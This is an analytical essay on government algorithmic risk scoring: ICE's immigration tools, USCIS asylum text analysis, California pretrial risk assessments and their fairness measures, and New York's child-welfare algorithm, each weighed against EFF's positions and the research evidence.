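The model's inputs included how many violations the person had, how long they had been in the programme and whether they had a travel document. *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024), an Associated Press article, describes the letter to Just Futures Law in which DHS gave these details. The model also used age and sex.

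Any of these facts could be wrong. Suppose the app fails to recognise a woman's face and someone records the missed check-in as a violation. Her score rises from 2 to 4, and an officer unaware of the fault puts her on a GPS tracker. Errors in old cases could also distort the model, since it learned from what ICE had recorded as absconding. DHS acknowledged that a false positive could lead to stricter monitoring. It reported testing the model and having its chief AI officer review it, but the entry gives no error rate.

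The woman would have had little chance to find the mistake, and she could not dispute a score she did not know about. According to *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory* (Shah, 2025), DHS said in its previous inventory that it would not notify the person or their lawyer of the score. In the 2025 entry, DHS said that law, operational limits or government guidance ruled out an appeal. She could still ask for looser monitoring.

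ICE could probably have told people which facts raised their scores. DHS's description of the model suggests a form of logistic regression, a standard method that gives each factor a weight and combines the weighted factors into a probability. In EFF's terms, the model may well have been interpretable, but ICE did not explain its results to the people it scored.

By July 2026, DHS was listing the Hurricane Score as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). That probably means ICE has stopped using it, but Shah found that DHS had removed some earlier tools from its inventory only because it no longer considered them AI.

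### How software flagged asylum stories

Asylum applicants describe what happened to them and what they fear. USCIS's Asylum Text Analytics scanned these accounts for language repeated across applications, a possible sign of "plagiarism-based fraud". This was reasonable to look for, because some people sell invented stories to asylum seekers, and software can compare a new application with millions of others, which no officer could do.

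But honest applications can share language too. If two sisters fled the same attack and used the same translator, their applications might describe it in the same words. The software would flag the match, and an officer would have to decide whether it meant fraud or a shared experience. Mao and colleagues could not establish how USCIS distinguished ordinary overlap from fraud, or when in the process the software made its recommendations.

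They also warned of bias against people with limited English, citing evidence that cheating detectors often misclassify essays by non-native speakers. That evidence is weak here because those detectors estimate whether a machine wrote a text, while USCIS was looking for repeated language. Applicants with limited English probably rely more on shared translators and templates, which is a better reason for concern.

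A fraud finding can lead to a lifetime bar from the United States and even criminal prosecution. Frankel (2026) argues in the *Rutgers Law Review* that USCIS uses AI to label more asylum applications as frivolous, and that applicants lose other rights as well as asylum as a result. The sisters could explain the overlap if an officer mentioned it at an interview, but USCIS did not tell applicants that the software had flagged them, according to Mao and colleagues. Refugees International asked for records about the tool in December 2022 and sued two years later to get an answer, according to its *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information*.

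DHS shut down Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024, and Shah credits pressure from civil rights groups with closing some AI programmes. Similar software may still be in use. *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the immigration services company Alma, describes a "Sentence Similarity Model" that DHS lists for its asylum directorate.

### Did human review protect detainees?

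DHS usually responds to such worries by saying that officers make the decisions. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment allows an unusually good test of that claim, because ICE changed what the tool could recommend and researchers could see how officers responded.

ICE has used the tool since about 2013 to help decide whether to detain people it arrests. An officer asked dozens of questions, which could take 30 minutes or more, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. The tool assessed the person's flight risk and danger to the public, then recommended detention, bond, release or referral to a supervisor. The officer could accept or override the recommendation.

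ICE reportedly removed the bond recommendation from its risk assessment tool in 2015, and it removed the release recommendation in June 2017. The tool could still rate someone as low risk, but it could no longer recommend simply releasing them. DHS said it made the 2017 change to align the tool with President Trump's executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention*. ICE maintained that the tool could still make recommendations on bond eligibility, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*.

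Detained immigrants sued ICE's New York office in 2020. Their evidence included these figures for people whom the tool rated as both a low flight risk and a low danger, which Hellerstein, in *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), set out in his opinion as the judge:

| Decision | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
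| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |
| Total | 874 | 322 |

These figures do not isolate the effect of the software. The detainees alleged that the New York office had also adopted a blanket policy against release in mid-2017. ICE denied this, noting that 2,108 of its 2,477 New York arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. But that explains little about the people in the table, since ICE's own tool had rated them low risk. Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction, and ICE had to go back to assessing each person individually.

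The figures came from David Hausman, then a doctoral student. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) later used the suddenness of the 2017 change to estimate its effect. Release decisions fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterwards they disagreed with detention slightly more often, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them. Judges in criminal bail cases have been much more willing to reject recommendations to detain.

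Human review therefore gave detainees little protection from the change. ICE officers may have deferred to the new software mainly because they saw it as a sign of what their supervisors wanted, rather than because of automation bias. If so, training them to distrust algorithms would not help much. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm, and they concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that policy preferences drove its recommendations.

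This also limits what a ban on AI could achieve, because ICE doesn't need an algorithm to detain almost everyone. In March 2025, lawyers alleged that its New York office was doing so again, in breach of a 2022 settlement. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) entry on the case, they said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025.

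### DHS's case for its tools

DHS argues that its tools help officers review large amounts of information quickly and consistently. It told the Associated Press that it never uses AI output as the sole basis for a law enforcement action or a denial of benefits. The point about consistency is a good one, because research cited by Mao and colleagues shows that asylum decisions in immigration court depend mainly on the political climate and the judge, not on the merits of the case. They fear that AI will copy this human bias, but the system's record is also a reason to want a tool that treats similar cases alike. DHS could show whether its tools do this by publishing their error rates by nationality and language.

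DHS has become more open about which AI tools it uses. DHS (2024) listed 158 active uses of AI and identified 39 of them as affecting safety or rights. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the inventory DHS published in January 2026 contained 238 uses, including 86 for law enforcement, and ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year.

However, DHS has also exempted some tools from safeguards because a human reviewed their output. The legal website Just Security criticised it for classifying these tools as not affecting rights. If officers follow the output anyway, as they did with the detention tool, the exemption removes safeguards where people most need them.

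### The rules that replaced Biden's

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and OMB issued new instructions that April. These cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff and offer appeals. But OMB dropped the requirements to notify people of decisions against them and to let them opt out. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

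In the January inventory, DHS classified 51 active uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS decided another 46 were not high-impact, even though they fell into categories that OMB presumes to be. Those 46 included ELITE, Palantir software that extracts information from records to help ICE find people. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only addresses and that these are not a principal basis for decisions, but a wrong address could send officers to the wrong family's home.

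DHS published its updated safeguards in July, three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing information, but FedScoop found that ICE had reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. OMB exempts limited pilots from the minimum safeguards. ICE had also deleted the tool's entries on risk management, all of which had previously read "in-progress".

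### Speech and age

EFF would object to social media screening even if the software made no mistakes. In May 2025 EFF (2025) opposed a USCIS plan to collect social media identifiers on nine immigration forms, which affect more than 3.5 million people a year. That October it helped three labour unions sue the State Department and DHS over the use of AI and other automated tools to monitor what visa holders say online. The unions argue that the government is violating the First Amendment by punishing people for their views. Better software would not resolve that complaint, because a tool that found every critic of government policy would give visa holders even more reason to keep quiet.

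Accuracy matters more in Britain, where EFF joined more than 60 groups in 2026 in asking the government to halt face-based age estimation at the border. The Home Office wants to use the technology when officials doubt an asylum seeker's claim to be a child. If the software estimates that a 16-year-old is 19, the child could end up in accommodation or detention with adults. Border officials also make mistakes when they judge age by eye, so a fair test would compare their estimates with the software's for young people whose ages are known. Such a test would be hard to do well because many asylum seekers have no reliable proof of their date of birth.

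## When does EFF accept risk scores in courts and child welfare?

Criminal courts score people too, for much the same purpose as ICE did. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home until trial. American judges have traditionally set cash bail, a sum that defendants lose if they don't come back to court, and people who cannot pay it stay in jail. A pretrial risk tool gives the judge another basis for the decision, a risk score that estimates how likely someone is to miss court or be arrested again before trial.

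### How a record becomes a category

Most California counties use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid scientists to develop. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, explain how it works:

1. The tool takes nine facts about the defendant: age, and eight from the criminal record, such as past convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or sex.
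2. A formula, the same everywhere, turns these into a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime.
3. Each county's own framework turns the scores into a recommendation about release, bail and monitoring.
4. The judge sees the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation, and can ignore them all.

The third step is a policy choice, so the same record can lead to release in one county and bail in another. The PSA also relies on coarse facts. Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out that it treats someone who missed court because of illness and came in the next day the same as someone who fled the state.

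California's S.B. 10, which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018, would have abolished cash bail and given risk categories legal force from October 2019. Each county would have chosen a tool and sorted the people it arrested into low, medium and high risk. Low-risk people would generally have gone home, and officials would have had discretion over medium-risk people. High-risk people would have had to stay in jail at least until arraignment, their first court appearance. Mother Jones (2018) expected courts to hold most of them for longer. The law did not specify how to calculate the risk levels, which EFF criticized that year. A county that set its high-risk threshold at a score of 5 instead of 6 would have automatically jailed more people.

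### What EFF asked for in 2018

California's Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, drafted two rules to put S.B. 10 into practice. One told courts to give "significant weight" to the score, a phrase that Koepke, in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, criticised as too vague to guide anyone. EFF asked for ten safeguards:

1. Tools must score the risk of missing court separately from the risk of a dangerous crime, and should distinguish deliberate flight from other absences.
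2. The council must define what scores predict, and base the thresholds for low, medium and high on the state's policy goals.
3. Each score must come with every factor, definition and weight, so that someone else can reproduce it.
4. Courts must not rely on a tool if its vendor refuses to disclose how it was developed.
5. Courts must consider how confident the tool is in each score.
6. Defendants must be able to challenge the score and the tool, with access to its training data, error rates and bias tests.
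7. Courts must not reuse a pretrial score for sentencing, probation or parole.
8. Independent researchers must have validated the tool within the past 12 months and tested its errors by race and gender, and defendants must get the results.
9. Courts may use scores to choose conditions of release, but not to decide whether to detain someone rated medium risk.
10. Tools and officials must ignore arrests that did not lead to conviction when they assess the risk of a dangerous crime.

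A tool can rate two defendants "medium" even if its training data included thousands of cases like the first defendant's and only a dozen like the second's. A judge who sees only the category cannot tell that the second rating deserves less confidence.

Keeping scores out of detention decisions would have mattered most, but the council could not have done this fully because S.B. 10 required jail before arraignment for people rated high risk. That requirement would have applied even if the council had accepted all ten safeguards.

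### Voters kept bail, and courts kept the tools

S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail industry forced a referendum on it, Proposition 25, and in November 2020 voters rejected the law by about 56% to 44%. EFF took no position because it thought neither outcome would create a fair system. It said courts should not use risk tools "unless they are equitable, transparent, and fair", and doubted that any tool could easily meet that condition. The Pretrial Justice Institute, long a leading advocate of the tools, withdrew its support in 2020 and said "We made a mistake", according to Local News Matters.

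The vote kept cash bail but did not remove the tools, which 49 of California's 58 counties were already using. All 58 use them now, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). Thirty-seven counties use the PSA or are adopting it, and the others use tools from Ohio, Virginia or California. Programmes produced 191,381 risk reports in the year to June 2025, excluding Los Angeles, which was changing its computer system. Judges consider the score alongside other information.

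California has adopted a weaker version of EFF's demand for independent checks every year. S.B. 36, a 2019 law, requires agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the studies, as the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* explains.

The California Supreme Court's ruling in *In re Kowalczyk* (Guerrero, 2026) may do more to limit the effect of a high risk score. Gerald Kowalczyk, a homeless man with more than 60 past convictions, tried to buy a $7 cheeseburger with a credit card he had found. He scored in the highest risk category, and a judge set bail at $75,000, then revoked it. He spent six months in jail. The court unanimously held that most defendants have a right to release before trial. The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026) explains that prosecutors who want someone jailed before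 trial must now show that a constitutional exception applies, and a judge must hold a hearing. The exceptions are mostly for violent offences, and a high score alone doesn't meet that test. But the practical effect is uncertain, since UCLA researchers found no evidence that a 2021 ruling against unaffordable bail had reduced the jail population.

### Is EFF for or against the tools?

In July 2018, a few months before it sent the council its safeguards, EFF joined more than 100 groups in a statement opposing pretrial risk assessment tools. The statement, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, says that jurisdictions should end cash bail and release most accused people "without the use of 'risk assessment' instruments". If courts use the tools anyway, it says, the tools must never recommend detention and must recommend release in most cases, and defence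 lawyers must be able to inspect and challenge the inputs.

These positions are compatible, because a group can oppose a tool and still ask for safeguards in case it loses. EFF introduced its recommendations as guardrails "if court systems must use them". But there is some tension. EFF described the statement as asking jurisdictions to stop using the tools until they had considered the risks, which is milder than the actual statement. EFF's 2020 condition also implies that it could accept a tool that was fair enough, whereas the coalition would rather courts had none.

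Human Rights Watch opposes any use of risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Courthouse News reported that the group first supported S.B. 10 but withdrew its support, partly because the bill gave judges more discretion to jail people. Human Rights Watch objects that a score judges one person by how other people behaved, and no audit could fix that. It wants lawmakers to narrow the grounds for detention and require individual hearings. But judges also draw on experience with other defendants when they expect a man who has missed three court dates to miss a fourth. The better argument for a hearing is that the man can explain why he missed those dates.

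### Why "unbiased" has no single meaning

EFF's demand for bias testing runs into a mathematical problem. Suppose a tool flags people who it predicts will miss court, and it scores 100 people in each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged rightly | 30 | 18 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 of 50 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
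| False positive rate | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 70 (17%) |

The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who would have come to court. By the first measure in the table the tool is fair, because a flag means the same thing in both groups. By the second it is unfair, because a reliable person in group A is more than twice as likely to get a flag. The two measures are connected:

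False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

Here p is the share of the group who would miss court, c is the share of those people whom the tool flags, and v is the share of flags that are correct. Both c and v are 60% in each group, so the difference in p alone produces 40% in one group and 17% in the other.

The county could try to fix this by flagging only 30 people in group A, 21 of them correctly. Group A's false positive rate would fall to 18% (9 of 50), close to group B's. But flags would now be correct 70% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so flagged people in group B could complain that the county was acting on weaker evidence against them. The tool would also miss 29 of the 50 people in group A who would not turn up, instead of 20.

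This happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that the news organisation ProPublica examined in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that among defendants labelled high risk, similar proportions of each group reoffended. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both ProPublica and Northpointe were right. Koepke told the Judicial Council that the conflict between these two measures affects every tool as long as rearrest rates differ between groups.

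In its safeguards, EFF calls for error rates by race and for a tool to satisfy some scientifically supported fairness criterion, but it doesn't specify which one. EFF has used more than one measure itself. It cited false positive rates when it criticized COMPAS, but for a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, it cited the share of children flagged for mandatory investigation, which was 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. The tool in the table also fails by that measure, since it flags 50 people in one group and 30 in the other.

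The demand can still work if the state chooses the measure before anyone runs the test. Otherwise, vendors and critics can each pick a measure that gives the result they want. The false positive rate is a strong candidate for decisions about jail, because each false positive is a person who might be jailed needlessly.

The group difference may be partly an error. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, its members will look riskier than they are. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review, therefore rates studies of missed court dates as more reliable, because missed dates depend less on policing. The review finds that the tools have predictive power, but that field studies rarely discuss distortions in their data.

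### Do scores improve judges' decisions?

The best-known argument for the tools is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, who studied bail decisions in New York City. Because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they compared judges who saw similar cases but differed in strictness. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and simulated an algorithm jailing the riskiest of them until it jailed as large a share of defendants as stricter judges did. They estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by about 42% without more missed dates. But the algorithm made the decisions in this simulation, so the study could not show what judges would do with a score.

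Two randomised trials of the PSA have since tested that. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court employee numbered cases as they came in, which made it essentially random whether the judge saw the PSA (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). Judges agreed with the PSA in about 75% of cases when they saw it, compared with 70% when they did not. But seeing it did not make them better at setting bail for the people who would otherwise miss court or offend and releasing the rest. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, mainly by imposing bail on more people who did not need it.

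In Utah, the PSA's recommendations were more lenient than the judges' decisions. Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges made the first decision from paper files without hearing from the defendant. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who had not seen it released about 20% of defendants, and judges who had seen it released about 28%. The score therefore got some people out of jail, or at least spared them having to find bail money. Whether this made decisions better overall depends on how much harm one assigns to unnecessary bail and how much to new crimes, with the PSA looking better the more harm one assigns to unnecessary bail.

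The Utah study also shows a general flaw in risk scores. A score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Someone who forgets court dates may get a high score but need only a text message reminder. Fifty-three California counties now send these reminders.

Results outside the trials have been mixed too. Human Rights Watch noted that pretrial jailing fell significantly in New Jersey, where the tool was one part of a larger reform, but not in Kentucky, and that it rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted the PSA. The Judicial Council of California reported an "overall positive impact" from a pilot that assessed 422,151 people, but it was evaluating its own programme. On this evidence, EFF is right to reject the idea that a score is automatically fairer than a judge. But EFF's ninth safeguard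 could keep some people in jail if it prevented judges from seeing a low score when deciding whether to detain someone.

### New York's family scores

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports of child abuse and neglect, has used an algorithm since 2018 to estimate which children are likely to suffer severe harm. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) revealed that the algorithm uses 279 variables. They include the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and how many calls ACS has received about the child. The algorithm does not use race directly, but ACS acknowledged in an internal audit that location could partly stand in for it.

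ACS can give an extra review to only 200 or 300 cases a month, and the algorithm helps choose them. After the algorithm flags a case, a senior specialist may tell investigators to interview relatives, call teachers, or consult lawyers and clinical experts. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or even its own caseworkers about the flag. This may protect caseworkers from automation bias, since they cannot defer to a score they do not know about. But a mother cannot object if the algorithm has counted an old, unfounded complaint against her.

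EFF criticised the tool in June 2025 for its secrecy, its old data and the likelihood that it would amplify discrimination. Black families in New York are reported to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, so a tool that counts past calls will tend to score them higher. EFF concluded that the state should not use such tools for "rights-determining decisions", and that any other use needs independent auditing. EFF also wrote that it was unclear what auditing, if any, had taken place, which was less fair because The Markup had already described the internal audit. The age of the data is uncertain, since The Markup reported that the tool was based on cases from 2013 and 2014, while Just Tech gives 2009 to 2017 for the agency's models.

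That audit found that the tool predicted harm better than the agency's old criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. It also found that the tool's predictions of harm were more likely to be wrong than right, because severe harm is rare. That error rate could be acceptable if a flag only led staff to review the file again, but it is harder to defend when a flag leads to calls to a child's school.

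ACS replies that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias, that it checks whether the model performs similarly across racial groups, and that staff make every decision about a family. Defector reported in 2026 that ACS now has six algorithms, including one that helps it allocate 100 housing vouchers, and that it argues they need no public oversight because they only prioritise cases for review. ACS has not studied whether the extra reviews change what happens to families, and says that an experiment to find out is not feasible. It could hardly withhold review from the children who seem most at risk, but it could compare families just above the cutoff with families just below it, without denying a review to anyone who would now get one.
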